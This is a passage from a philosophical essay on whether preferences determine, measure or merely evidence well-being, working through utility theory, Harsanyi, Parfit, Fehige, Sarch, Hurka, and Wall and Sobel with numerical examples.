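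These arguments do not all support proportionality. Railton's point about alienation, which Heathwood also uses to support the desire theory, requires only that a person's good appeal to them to some degree. A better argument starts from the claim that desire is the source of value. If the friendship is good for the user only because they want it, then only something about that desire can explain why the friendship is better or worse for them than the game, and the obvious candidate is the desire's strength.

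### Numbers from gambles

Strengths have to be numbers before anyone can add them up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of scoring outcomes by gambles works if the person's preferences meet four requirements:

- **Completeness:** the person can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- **Continuity:** if they rank X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to them as Y.
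- **Independence:** if they prefer X to Y, they also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

For anyone who meets these requirements, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble with probability p of X and otherwise Z:

u(gamble) = p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(Z)

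Suppose Lena would rather holiday in the mountains than on the coast, and would rather go to the coast than stay at home. If we give the mountains a utility of 10 and home a utility of 0, we can find the utility of the coast by offering her a choice between the coast for certain and a gamble between the mountains and home. She takes the gamble if it gives her a 90 percent chance of the mountains and refuses it at 50 percent. At 70 percent, she doesn't mind which she gets, so the coast has a utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

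The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with the friendship and the game. If u fits Lena's preferences, so does any function αu + β with α greater than zero, where β moves the zero point and α changes the unit. For example, subtracting 7 from every score gives the mountains 3, the coast 0 and home −7, and the gamble is still worth the same as the coast.

This is often enough for one person's choices. On every such scale, going to the coast instead of staying at home does Lena 70 percent as much good as going to the mountains would. But we can't tell from the scores whether staying at home would be bad for her or just less good than either trip.

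The lack of a unit becomes a problem when a second person is involved. Suppose Lena is traveling with Omar, who prefers the coast.

| | Mountains | Coast | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Omar | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 17 | 0 |
| Total with Lena's scores doubled | 26 | 24 | 0 |

The coast wins on the original scores, but doubling Lena's scores makes the mountains win without changing what she prefers. Requiring everyone's best outcome to score 10 and their worst to score 0, as in the original table, would rule out the doubling, but it assumes that the holiday matters equally to both of them. If Omar hardly cares where they go, this rule gives him too much say.

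Harsanyi used von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers in a famous argument for utilitarianism, published in 1955. Imagine someone judging which outcomes are best for a whole society. Suppose that the judge's rankings meet the four requirements, that every individual's preferences do too, and that the judge goes along with the individuals whenever they all agree. Harsanyi proved that the judge must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

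W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem does not supply the weights in this sum, although the sum looks like the utilitarian one. Doubling Lena's scores and halving her weight leaves W unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses a unit for each person. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark added that the utilities may not measure welfare even for a single person. If Lena dislikes risk, she will want a high chance of the mountains before she gives up a guaranteed trip to the coast. That raises the coast's score, though she may like the coast no more than a bolder traveler does.

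Harsanyi separately proposed comparing people's welfare by having a spectator imagine living Lena's life with Lena's tastes, then Omar's with Omar's, and rank gambles between such lives. These "extended preferences" would put everyone on one scale. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* objects that empathy has limits, since Lena may have characteristics that matter to her welfare but that the spectator could not acquire without becoming a different person. Spectators may also disagree. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2017) found that combining the spectators' rankings runs into a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2018), they argue that the program either contradicts the ordinary preference theory, yields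 too few comparisons, or takes on other odd commitments. The measure view can therefore get numbers for one person from that person's preferences, but it needs further information to add up the welfare of several people.

### The icicle man and the addict

Suppose Kraut's icicle man wants to knock down icicles with a strength of 6. On the desire-satisfaction theory, he gains as much from doing so as the user gains from a beloved computer game, and six times as much as the user gains from a weakly favored friendship. In *Desire and the Human Good*, Kraut argues that theories of this kind are too accepting of the desires we happen to have and give us too little basis for evaluating them.

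A desire theorist can accept the result. Heathwood describes the reply that people with odd desires are no worse off for having them, and that we can still criticize those desires on moral or aesthetic grounds. He notes a possible problem with this reply. If satisfying the man's desire benefits him, then either there is some reason to help pay for his trucks, or the fact that something would benefit a person isn't always a reason to do it.

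Parfit objects to adding up the strengths of satisfied desires. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become very painful if unsatisfied for an hour. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful. Parfit will give you all the drug you need, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now. On the view that strength fixes value, if the desire has a strength of 9, satisfying it every day adds 3,285 units to your welfare each year. Parfit finds it implausible that he would be benefiting you.

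His solution was to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would presumably prefer a life without the addiction, so the injections make your life worse, however many desires they satisfy. This replaces the sum over desires with a value for a whole life, which depends on how strongly the person prefers that life to others.

Heathwood has two worries about Parfit's appeal to global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole. The first is that some people live in the moment and never form such preferences, and others are unable to. The second is that global preferences can be self-sacrificing. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers and you divert it onto yourself. You preferred the life that ends there, so Parfit's proposal implies that dying was best for you. A theory that adds up satisfied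 desires avoids this conclusion, because death prevents you from satisfying all the desires you would have gone on to satisfy, but such theories have trouble with the case of the addict.

### Wanting and being attracted

Heathwood counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, not those that merely dispose a person to act. On this view, Parfit's addict gains nothing from the drug, because nothing about it appeals to them. They take it much as Quinn's man turns on radios. Heathwood thinks the drug would benefit the addict if it did appeal to them every morning. The word "addiction" makes this hard to believe, but Parfit's drug does not require larger and larger doses, damage anyone's health or get in the way of work. Giving someone such a drug would be like introducing them to a new food that they come to love.

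The distinction also helps with the case of the icicle man. In Heathwood's view, people who are genuinely attracted to something take pleasure in it when they believe they have it. A man who knocks down icicles all winter without any pleasure is therefore not genuinely attracted to doing so, and his success does him no good. A man who loves doing it does benefit, which is easier to accept. It is still strange, though, that he might benefit more than most people do from their friends.

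Desires can be attractions or dispositions to act, and the strength of an attraction is how much the thing appeals to the person, while the strength of a disposition depends on what the person would choose. Heathwood takes an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she hears other visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She now wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur. She would choose that over nearly anything else she wants that day and would pay more for it, so if choices fix strength, overhearing the remark gave her a tremendous benefit. But she knows that dinosaurs are extinct, and the thought of not being eaten by one has little or no appeal to her, so if attraction fixes strength, she gained little or nothing.

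This is a problem for anyone who hoped to get the measure view's numbers from gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures what people would choose, and Lois's choices would give her desire an enormous score. The user with the backlog of messages might likewise give up the game, and much else, to keep the friendship from ending, yet feel almost no pull toward it this month. The friendship would then score much higher by their choices than by their feelings. Heathwood grants that attraction is harder to measure than choice, but replies that making welfare easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. That is a fair defense of the theory, but it still leaves the theory without numbers, and one reason for adopting it was that it promised a definite rate of exchange between goods.

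### Creating a desire and then satisfying it

In the preface to *Preferences* (1998), Christoph Fehige and Ulla Wessels say they believe that welfare is, in essence, all about preferences. Fehige nevertheless objects that satisfying a preference adds nothing to the value of a life. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes his example, in which we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Her new desire is satisfied, but we don't seem to have done her a favor. Fehige concludes that a satisfied desire is no better for a person than no desire at all, and that only frustrated desires affect their welfare, by lowering it, a view he calls antifrustrationism.

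Hemmerich compares this rule with three others and tests it on Beth, a prisoner who badly wants to be free. She could escape through a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that would permanently remove her desire for freedom. In the table, which uses invented numbers, Beth's satisfied desires have a total strength of 6, her desire for freedom has a strength of 4, and her other frustrated desires have a total strength of 2.

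| Rule for welfare | Beth now | Gains a new satisfied desire of strength 4 | Escapes | Takes the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires only | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Satisfied as a share of all desires | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Minus frustrated (Fehige) | −6 | −6 | −2 | −2 |

Fehige's rule implies that the pill does Beth as much good as freedom, and that she should take the pill because the tunnel might fail. Hemmerich finds this absurd. The rule also implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for a person than never having been born, and that a life with one frustrated desire is worse than never having been born. Fehige accepts these consequences, but most people will not, and they can point to cases in which new desires do seem to be good for someone. Dietz gives the example of a carefree teenager with no particular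 desires about the distant future. An early death would deprive the teenager of a great deal, mostly the satisfaction of desires they don't have yet.

The other rules have trouble with desires that are already satisfied when they begin. Hemmerich imagines Gertrude, who at 80 forms a desire to live past 70, without feeling grateful or glad about her age. On all three rules she is now better off (unless, on the rule about shares, every desire she had was already satisfied). She could do better still by wanting to live past 65, 60 and 55. Heathwood could answer that none of this appeals to Gertrude. But Hemmerich once hoped that e^(iπ) + 1 = 0 was true because it was so beautiful. That sounds like genuine attraction, yet it is hard to believe that merely forming the hope improved Hemmerich's life.

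Dietz shows why it is difficult to defend the obvious compromise that it is good to satisfy the desires people have but not to give them new ones. Suppose someone hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis does her no good, but getting the book surely does, now that she wants it. If satisfying this desire counts, however, then hypnotizing her and giving her the book seems to leave her better off than leaving her alone. Dietz considers making benefit relative to a point of view, so that a desire does not count from the point of view of someone deciding whether to create it but does count from everyone else's. How well someone's life goes would then depend on who is judging it, which Dietz regards as a serious drawback. Kate's tree remains a problem for any theory on which satisfied desires add value, though a smaller one if the pill only makes her say that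 she wants a red tree than if it makes her love the sight of one.

### Desires that come and go

A desire's strength can change from hour to hour, so this view needs a rule for which moment's strength fixes the value. One answer is the moment when the desire is satisfied. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this gives too much weight to passing moods. An enraged driver may want to shout at another motorist more than a writer wants to finish a book after years of work. On this answer, shouting would then do the driver more good than finishing the book would do the writer. Finishing the book would also be worth much less if the writer's enthusiasm dipped just before the last page.

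Heathwood suggested treating desires as lasting only for an instant, so that a changing desire is really a series of desires, each with its own strength. Mariqueo-Russell points out that the total value then depends on how long a desire is being satisfied, as well as on its strength. If an instant lasts one second, a person who wants to play football satisfies 5,400 desires in a 90-minute match, while a climber who wants to reach the summit of Everest satisfies only one, on arriving. The climber's desire would have to be thousands of times stronger for its satisfaction to do as much good.

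Mariqueo-Russell's alternative is to take a desire's average strength over its lifetime and increase the benefit according to how long the person has had it:

benefit = average strength × f(duration)

Here f rises with time, but more and more slowly, and perhaps eventually stops rising. Without that limit, a faint wish held for decades would outweigh almost everything else. The writer now gains more than the driver. But people can also increase a benefit by postponing it, so someone who wants to go for a run at some point today does better to wait until evening. Mariqueo-Russell replies that waiting often frustrates other desires, as when a thirsty person wants to be comfortable, and that when it frustrates none, the delay may really add value. An ambition to climb Everest can become part of who someone is, but this is less convincing for an evening run.

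The new formula also weakens one argument for the measure view, which is that this view takes the rate of exchange between goods from the person concerned. The rate of exchange between strength and duration comes from f, and Mariqueo-Russell chooses the shape of f to fit common intuitions about well-being. The writer may never have had a preference about how much the age of a desire should count.

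### Informed preferences

Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. The usual solution is to count only informed preferences, but he thinks the simple theory doesn't need this restriction. Eating the pie is good in itself for him because he craves it, but it will also make him ill and so frustrate many of his other desires, such as a desire to go hiking.

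Using informed preferences also raises problems. The philosopher James Griffin observed that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him caviar now would not benefit him. The standard response is Railton's, that the informed self chooses for the actual self. But an informed self might despise the actual self's ignorance and wish it ill. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would prevent that, but it would make the theory circular, because what is good for a person would be defined as what someone who wants what is good for them would want for them.

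Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a less demanding version that uses informed preferences instead of ideal ones. Ideal preferences are what a person would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed preferences need only rest on accurate information about the options and on considered judgment, and they can be partly inconsistent. Fumagalli thinks critics have good arguments against theories based on actual or ideal preferences, but not against those based on informed preferences.

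Some critics say that the theory imagines a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Fumagalli replies that economists can identify informed preferences without assuming such an agent. On an approach developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice varies with how the options are presented, it is indeterminate which is better, unless some of the choices rest on a clear mistake about what the options are. Some critics also doubt that anyone can reconstruct informed preferences from inconsistent choices. Fumagalli answers that the inconsistencies are rarely widespread enough to prevent this. People who notice that their preferences run in a circle are often willing to revise them. If people will pay different amounts for the same thing in different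 settings, economists can still set upper and lower limits on what it is worth to them.

This is a reasonable defense of informed preferences as a guide to which options are better for people, but it doesn't give the measure view enough support. Limits on what something is worth give a range rather than an amount, and two goods whose ranges overlap may have no definite order. Fumagalli also allows economists to treat preferences as patterns of choice for some purposes and as mental attitudes for others. Lois's desire about the dinosaur is very strong on one of these conceptions and close to zero on the other, so a theory that fixes value by strength must specify which conception it uses.

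Some also suspect that the appeal to informed preferences tacitly relies on objective value. It is hard to see why full and vivid information would stop someone from wanting to count blades of grass, in John Rawls's example, or to knock down icicles. Heathwood reports that some people think those who expect it to are unconsciously assuming that becoming informed removes desires for things that aren't good to get. If so, something other than desire determines what is good. The economists McQuillin and Sugden similarly call complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative".

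Fumagalli accepts that reconstructing informed preferences typically depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare, but says this is because the concept of welfare is partly evaluative on any theory. How much Fumagalli concedes here depends on the assumptions. Fumagalli defends the requirements of information and consistency by arguing that meeting them tends to bring people "higher welfare-relevant payoffs". The examples are people who fail to achieve their own goals because they are misinformed, or who lose money because their preferences are circular. Judging payoffs by people's own goals introduces no objective goods. But the icicle man knows all about icicles, has consistent preferences and is achieving his goal, so he passes the test. To exclude him, the test would have to include a judgment that his goal is not worth achieving.

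## The views that preference is evidence, or one factor among several

Someone who rejects both the condition view and the measure view can still think that preferences matter to welfare. Preferences might be evidence of what is good for people. Or favoring a thing might add to its value, or multiply it, even though the thing would do some good for a person who did not favor it. The same person could accept both of these claims, because the first is about how to find out what benefits people and the second is about what the benefits are.

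### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Governments often judge whether a policy is worth its cost by estimating how much people would pay for its effects. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that this procedure measures welfare by the satisfaction of preferences, and takes willingness to pay as a sign of what people prefer. But a person's preference may not be about their own welfare, or it may rest on a mistake. A woman might pay $50 a year to protect a wetland she will never visit, entirely for the sake of the birds. A man might pay nothing for a water filter because he doesn't know that his pipes contain lead. Hausman and McPherson conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction.

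They still think that economists can learn about welfare from preferences. People who are trying to benefit themselves, and who are good judges of how to do it, tend to prefer what is better for them. Their preferences are therefore reliable evidence of their welfare, even though preferring something isn't what makes it good for them.

Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. As Fanciullo explains in *On Sense and Preference*, Hausman would let economists treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, provided that those people know enough about their options, use good judgment, and choose out of self-interest. To check these conditions, economists can rely on platitudes about well-being, such as that good friends typically make people's lives better.

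Treating preferences as evidence of well-being should appeal to officials who do not want to choose between philosophical theories of it. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, quotes Hausman's claim that preference satisfaction can be evidence of well-being "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts". A hedonist can use preferences because people usually know what they enjoy, and an objective list theorist can use them because most people want friends and knowledge.

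In the friendship example, the user's refusal of help meets Hausman's conditions poorly. The user knows the friend well, but shame may be distorting their judgment, and a refusal meant to avoid insulting the friend would not be self-interested. The platitude about friends also suggests that the friendship is good for the user. The assistant would have little reason to conclude that the friendship is worthless to the user, though it might have other reasons to respect the refusal.

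Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the appeal to evidence does not yet fully solve the problem. One difficulty is that "self-interest" is ambiguous. Suppose Maya can spend the evening at a Spanish class or watching television. Nothing about the class appeals to her, but she believes that learning Spanish would be better for her. If acting out of self-interest means choosing what she thinks is best for her, she will go to the class. If it means choosing according to what genuinely attracts or repels her, as Fanciullo suggests, she will watch television.

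Each reading makes the evidence view less neutral than it looked. If self-interested people choose what they think is best for them, Maya's choices are only as reliable as her idea of well-being. If that idea is wrong, her choices will err in the same direction, and observing more of them won't correct the error. Fanciullo's reading avoids this problem and explains why Hausman's conditions seem plausible, since people who meet them get whatever attracts them most among the options they know about. But an objective list theorist need not agree that this makes them better off.

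Attraction is also hard to observe. People often misjudge their own feelings, so asking them is not reliable enough. Their choices are a worse guide, because they constantly choose things that don't attract them, such as going to the dentist. Fanciullo tentatively suggests that economists look instead at people's opportunities, including their access to work, hobbies and social groups.

### Deferring to people's values

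Haybron and Tiberius (2015) defend pragmatic subjectivism, on which policymakers should defer to people's own values, whichever theory of well-being is true. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, quotes them as basing policy "on people's values" rather than on their preferences. The two can differ greatly. A father may prefer to look at his phone every evening, yet care much more about reading to his children. Faster phones would satisfy his preferences, but shorter working hours might do more for what he values.

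Pragmatic subjectivism is a view about what policymakers should do, not about what is good for anyone. Suppose scientific knowledge benefits people whether or not they value it, and the members of some community do not value it. A pragmatic subjectivist can admit that they would be better off with more of it and still deny that the government should promote it for their benefit. This gives liberals much of what Dworkin wanted from the endorsement constraint without requiring them to claim that people benefit only from what they endorse.

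Pragmatic subjectivism also differs from the evidence view. If officials had overwhelming evidence that people's values were mistaken, those values would no longer be good evidence of welfare, but a pragmatic subjectivist would still have a reason to follow them. For the same reason, we can know that an assistant should defer to the user's values without knowing how much good the friendship does the user.

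### Enjoyment and goodness in Woodard's toy theory

Woodard uses a "toy theory" to illustrate holism, on which enjoyment and goodness each count alone but count for more together. Let E be how much a person enjoys something, and let G be how good the thing is. The person's well-being, W, is the sum of a contribution from enjoyment and a contribution from goodness:

W = Ec + Gc

Enjoyment contributes more when its object is better, and goodness contributes more when the person enjoys it more. Neither contribution falls to zero just because the other factor is missing. Woodard draws these relationships as graphs and gives no equations for them, but a simple pair with the right features is:

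Ec = E × (1 + G/10)

Gc = G × (1 + E/10)

The table applies these equations to the friendship, the game and the icicles, and supposes that the icicle man enjoys himself.

| | E | G | From enjoyment | From goodness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship, weakly enjoyed | 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| Game, greatly enjoyed | 6 | 2 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| Icicles, greatly enjoyed | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
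| Friendship, not enjoyed | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Friendship, greatly enjoyed | 6 | 8 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 23.6 |

A friendship that the user greatly enjoys is worth 23.6, more than the 14 you get by adding 6 and 8. With these numbers, the theory violates both constraints. The friendship does the user some good even if they don't favor it at all, and a weakly enjoyed friendship does slightly more good than a game they enjoy six times as much. Woodard doubts that the real relationships are this simple, and uses the theory only to show that hybrid theorists don't need joint necessity.

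In Heathwood's example, someone is choosing a concert for a friend who would enjoy Madonna much more than Miles Davis. Under the theory, the better gift depends on the choice of equations. If we give Davis the numbers used for the weakly enjoyed friendship and Madonna those used for the game, Davis is better by 10.6 to 10.4. If we then replace each 10 in the equations with a 5, so that enjoyment and goodness reinforce each other twice as much, Madonna is better by 12.8 to 12.2. The example therefore limits how much weight worth can have against a big difference in enjoyment.

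The example may be persuasive partly because the concert is a reward. People who want to thank a friend give her what she likes, even if something else would do her more good. Parents choosing between a museum and a theme park aren't thanking their child, and many think the museum could be better for the child even if the child would enjoy it less. However, Heathwood asks which concert would give the friend the best evening, and it's hard to believe that the Miles Davis concert would.

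### Sarch's Discount/Inflation Theory

Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, considers how happiness and success combine over a whole life. Jerry gets enormous pleasure from reading *Trash Magazine* and achieves nothing worthwhile. Kerry gets a quarter as much pleasure from the same sort of thing, and has success in worthwhile projects equal in amount to that pleasure. If welfare is happiness plus success, Jerry's life is twice as good as Kerry's, and more magazines could make it better without limit. Sarch finds both results implausible.

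On Sarch's Discount/Inflation Theory, a person's success affects how much their happiness is worth, and their happiness affects how much their success is worth. Let h be the net happiness in a life, meaning its pleasure minus its displeasure, and let s be the person's net success in worthwhile projects. When neither is negative, welfare is:

w = h^f(s) + s^g(h)

The exponent f(s) equals 1 when the person's success is exactly at a threshold, t, the level of a minimally successful life. It falls toward 0 as success drops below the threshold, which discounts happiness, and rises toward 2 as success increases, which inflates it. The function that Sarch proposes simplifies to:

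f(s) = 2 / (1 + e^(−k(s − t)))

Here k is about 1/t and controls how quickly the exponent changes. The other exponent, g(h), works the same way, with a threshold for happiness.

Suppose both thresholds are 100 and k is 0.01. Kerry has 100 units of happiness and 100 of success, so both exponents are 1 and total welfare is 200. Jerry has 400 units of happiness and no success, so the exponent on his happiness is about 0.54. His welfare is therefore 400^0.54, or about 25, whereas simple addition would give 400. Because the exponents change smoothly, a tiny gain in success never produces a sudden jump in welfare, whereas it could on another theory that Sarch considers.

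Sarch also says that the theory prevents people like Jerry from having an arbitrarily good life through happiness alone, but the formula sets no such limit. Jerry's welfare rises ever more slowly as he gets happier, yet it never stops rising, and it passes Kerry's 200 at about 19,000 units of happiness.

A more serious problem is that the formula's ranking of two lives can change with the units. If we measure the same two lives in units 100 times as large, the thresholds and k all become 1. Kerry then has a welfare of 2, while Jerry, with 4 units of happiness, has about 2.1. Jerry now has the better life, though neither life has changed. To use the formula, we would need to know the one correct unit for happiness and success, which is even more than the measure view requires.

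Sarch does not make enjoyment a condition of welfare. In another of Sarch's examples, which Hurka discusses, someone who cannot feel pleasure or pain achieves many remarkable goals. This life seems better than an equally joyless one spent watching paint dry. But success on Sarch's theory means satisfying worthwhile desires, so every benefit still requires some favoring attitude, either enjoyment or desire. If the user neither wanted nor enjoyed the friendship, it would not directly add to their welfare.

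The theory also doesn't account for what people take pleasure in. Jack gets his pleasure from *Trash Magazine* and succeeds in some worthwhile projects without enjoying them. Jill has as much pleasure and success, but she takes her pleasure in the projects. The formula gives them the same welfare. Sarch accepts this result when discussing the other theory, and thinks Jill's life is at most slightly better than Jack's.

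### Hurka on what the attitude contributes

Many hybrid theorists would say that Jill is much better off than Jack because she enjoys something that deserves to be enjoyed. Hurka argues that if this fit between a pleasure and its object is what matters, most hybrid theories are less subjective than they seem. Being a fitting response is an objective property of Jill's pleasure, much as being worthwhile is an objective property of her projects.

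A hybrid theorist could answer that the response has to be pleasant as well as fitting. But unpleasant responses, such as shame at one's own malice, can be fitting too. If they also add value to a life, pleasantness is irrelevant, and the theory combines two objective elements. If they add nothing, the theory has a subjective element, but its defenders need to explain why a fitting response should add value only when it feels good, and Hurka doesn't see how they could. He allows that pleasures such as eating chocolate may be good simply as pleasures, but then they are a separate item on the list of goods rather than part of a combined one.

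Hurka also doubts that the combination is worth much more than its parts. Aristotle was largely wrong about physics, and Hurka imagines him taking pleasure in his supposed knowledge of the laws of motion. On the toy theory, this pleasure is worth no more than equal pleasure in knocking down icicles, because Aristotle lacked the knowledge and so G is zero in both cases. Hurka thinks Aristotle's pleasure was significantly good, because knowledge is the right sort of thing to be pleased about. If he is right, some of the extra 9.6 units in the greatly enjoyed friendship may come from the user's fitting attitude, and would remain even if the friend had been deceiving them. The combination could also have some further value of its own, but Hurka thinks it is hard to tell.

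Wall and Sobel agree that an attitude that counts only when its object deserves it adds nothing subjective, because it only reflects value the object already has. On a theory that counts only these attitudes, someone who is unmoved by a good friendship is like a color-blind person in front of a beautiful painting. They get less out of the friendship because of their indifference, but their attitudes don't determine what is good for them.

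Wall and Sobel think that people's likings help determine what is good for them in matters of taste. Nobody has a reason to like the taste of mangoes more than the taste of peaches, but someone who likes mangoes more is better off with a mango. Parfit accepted that liking a present sensation can give people reasons even though they have no reason to like it, but he denied that desires can do the same. Wall and Sobel see no good basis for this distinction. If a liking that nothing justifies can make a flavor good for someone, then a desire that nothing justifies could make a collection of bottle caps good for them, at least if they know what they are getting and the desire does not conflict with any objective good. They add that preferences can settle which of two objective goods is better for a person when neither good is better than the other, as may be true of careers in music and medicine.

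### The case against requiring an attitude

Wall and Sobel call their theory a robust hybrid, because both attitudes and objective goods can benefit people on their own. Their argument against the condition view is aimed at people who already believe in objective goods:

1. Some things are objectively good for people, and a theory of welfare has to leave room for them to make a real difference to how much people benefit.
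2. The Betterness Constraint leaves almost no room, because objective value could then only break ties between things that a person values equally.
3. Anyone who believes in objective goods should therefore reject the Betterness Constraint.
4. The reason for accepting the Benefit Constraint is that a person's good should not be alien to them. But it is also alienating if something you value less is better for you than something you value more.
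5. So someone who gives up the Betterness Constraint to make room for objective goods has little ground for insisting that the Benefit Constraint hold without exception.

Subjectivists can escape this argument by rejecting the first step and keeping both constraints. Wall and Sobel are not trying to refute them.

The fourth step gets some support from an example about whisky. Suppose that you like both Lagavulin and Talisker but greatly prefer Lagavulin, and that nothing except taste is at stake. It would be bizarre to say that Talisker is much better for you. The Betterness Constraint can explain why, but the Benefit Constraint can't, since you like both whiskies. Wall and Sobel conclude that when no objective goods are involved, preferences fully determine how much better one option is than another. So they accept something like the measure view in cases like this one, but not for life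 in general.

Wall and Sobel use playing the violin as an example of a benefit without a favoring attitude. A violinist can sharpen her aesthetic appreciation, develop her talents and perhaps achieve something significant. They think these goods benefit her even if she doesn't enjoy playing or think it a good use of her time. Similarly, if parents are going to make a child do something she doesn't love, it is better for her to do something valuable than something worthless, even if she never comes to appreciate it.

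The violinist may favor something about her playing, since it is hard to imagine someone developing a finer appreciation of music without liking any of it. Her talent and achievements are better examples, because she could have them and feel nothing for them. Kagan would say that they make her life better without making her better off. Wall and Sobel respond that the benefit is hers because the achievements are hers, and that a good can belong to a person in this way whatever her attitude to it.

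Wall and Sobel still find a lot of truth in the idea that a person's good should appeal to them. They think some goods require a favorable attitude, so that friendship, for example, can't benefit people who don't enjoy their friend's company. Other goods benefit people less if they can't engage with them wholeheartedly, and more if they love them. Things with no objective value benefit people only if they favor them. So even on Wall and Sobel's theory, the assistant would need to know whether the user enjoys the friend's company, though it wouldn't need to know this about every other good in the user's life.

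They also think that a good life must be acceptable from both points of view. Someone could have knowledge, friends and great achievements, and appreciate all of them, but be in so much pain that their life was not good for them. And no amount of pleasure could make a completely pointless or debased life good. This limits how alienated people can be from a good life as a whole, but particular things can still benefit them without appealing to them.

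A defender of the condition view can best reply that the fourth step of the argument confuses two kinds of alienation. If Talisker turned out to be better for you, your good would still include something that appeals to you "in some degree", which is all Railton asked for. You would be alienated only from the fact that Talisker is better for you than Lagavulin. Every theory has to allow this kind of alienation, as Alwood argued with the case of John, who insisted that getting what he wanted had done nothing for him. By contrast, a violinist who feels nothing for her playing is alienated from the supposed good itself. Someone who believes in objective goods can therefore reject the Betterness Constraint and keep the Benefit Constraint. They can also agree with Wall and Sobel about the whiskies, because preferences can decide matters of pure taste on the condition view too.

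This reply works best if alienation is all or nothing. A violinist with even the faintest liking for her playing would then not be alienated from it, but would become completely alienated if she lost that liking. If alienation comes in degrees, she was already almost completely alienated. The defender of the condition view then has to explain why she could benefit enormously from playing while she still liked it faintly, but not at all once she stopped liking it.

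## Whether a preference condition makes value jump

Suppose two violinists, Iris and Judith, practice for the same hours and play equally well. They are alike except that Iris faintly likes playing and Judith feels nothing for it. If the skill and achievement in such playing are worth 100 units to anyone who favors them, the pure condition view implies that playing does Iris 100 units of good and Judith none. The discontinuity objection is that such a small difference in feeling can't make such a large difference to how well off someone is.

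### How large the jump can be

On the pure condition view, a thing's value for a person stays at g while their liking for it fades, and falls to zero when the liking is gone. The better the thing is, the larger the fall. Losing the last trace of liking costs 8 units if the thing is the friendship from the earlier examples, 100 if it is Iris's playing, and 10,000 if it is something a hundred times as good. The objection can be set out in three steps:

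1. Two people can be alike except that one of them faintly favors a thing and the other is indifferent to it.
2. On the pure condition view, the thing does the person who favors it g units more good, and g can be as large as we like.
3. An arbitrarily large difference in welfare cannot depend entirely on a tiny difference in attitude.

If all three are true, the pure condition view is false. Requiring a stronger attitude moves the jump but doesn't shrink it. If knowledge benefits only those who want it strongly, the jump comes between people who want it just strongly enough and people who want it very slightly less.

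In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) makes a closely related objection to theories with thresholds of pleasure and pain. Many people think that a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain can't rise above a certain level of well-being, however much knowledge and friendship it contains. Suppose that this limit applies from some exact amount of pain upward, and that lives with less pain can improve without limit. Pummer imagines two lives that are the same except that one contains exactly that amount of pain and the other slightly less. If both gain the same enormous amount of knowledge and friendship, the life with slightly less pain becomes enormously better than the other. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. The same reasoning applies to preference conditions, though they are not Pummer's target.

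The word "entirely" matters in the third step because small differences often lead to large ones. Pummer gives the example of running slightly faster and so winning a big race. Iris's faint liking might also keep her practicing for ten more years, and it would be no surprise if those years made her much better off. The objection applies only when nothing else changes along with the attitude.

Dividing a large good into many small ones doesn't remove the jump. One theory Pummer considers comes close to a preference condition, because each good has value only if it comes with a certain amount of pleasure, perhaps pleasure in that good. If a woman has 1,000 goods in her life, each worth 1 unit, and her liking for every one of them falls just below the required level, she loses only 1 unit on each good but 1,000 units in total. However many goods there are, we can make each shortfall in liking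 so small that all of them together are still slight.

Pummer admits to having little argument against hypersensitivity beyond its implausibility. Most philosophers accept that two things can't differ in value unless they differ in some other way too. It doesn't follow that an enormous difference in value requires more than a slight difference in other ways. A defender of the condition view can therefore accept the jump without contradiction, but has to believe that Iris is far better off than Judith.

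### From welfare to moral value

On the pure condition view, a pill that gave Judith the slightest liking for playing would do her 100 units of good. A classical utilitarian who held this view would have to give her the pill rather than do 99 units of good for someone else, perhaps by curing a painful illness.

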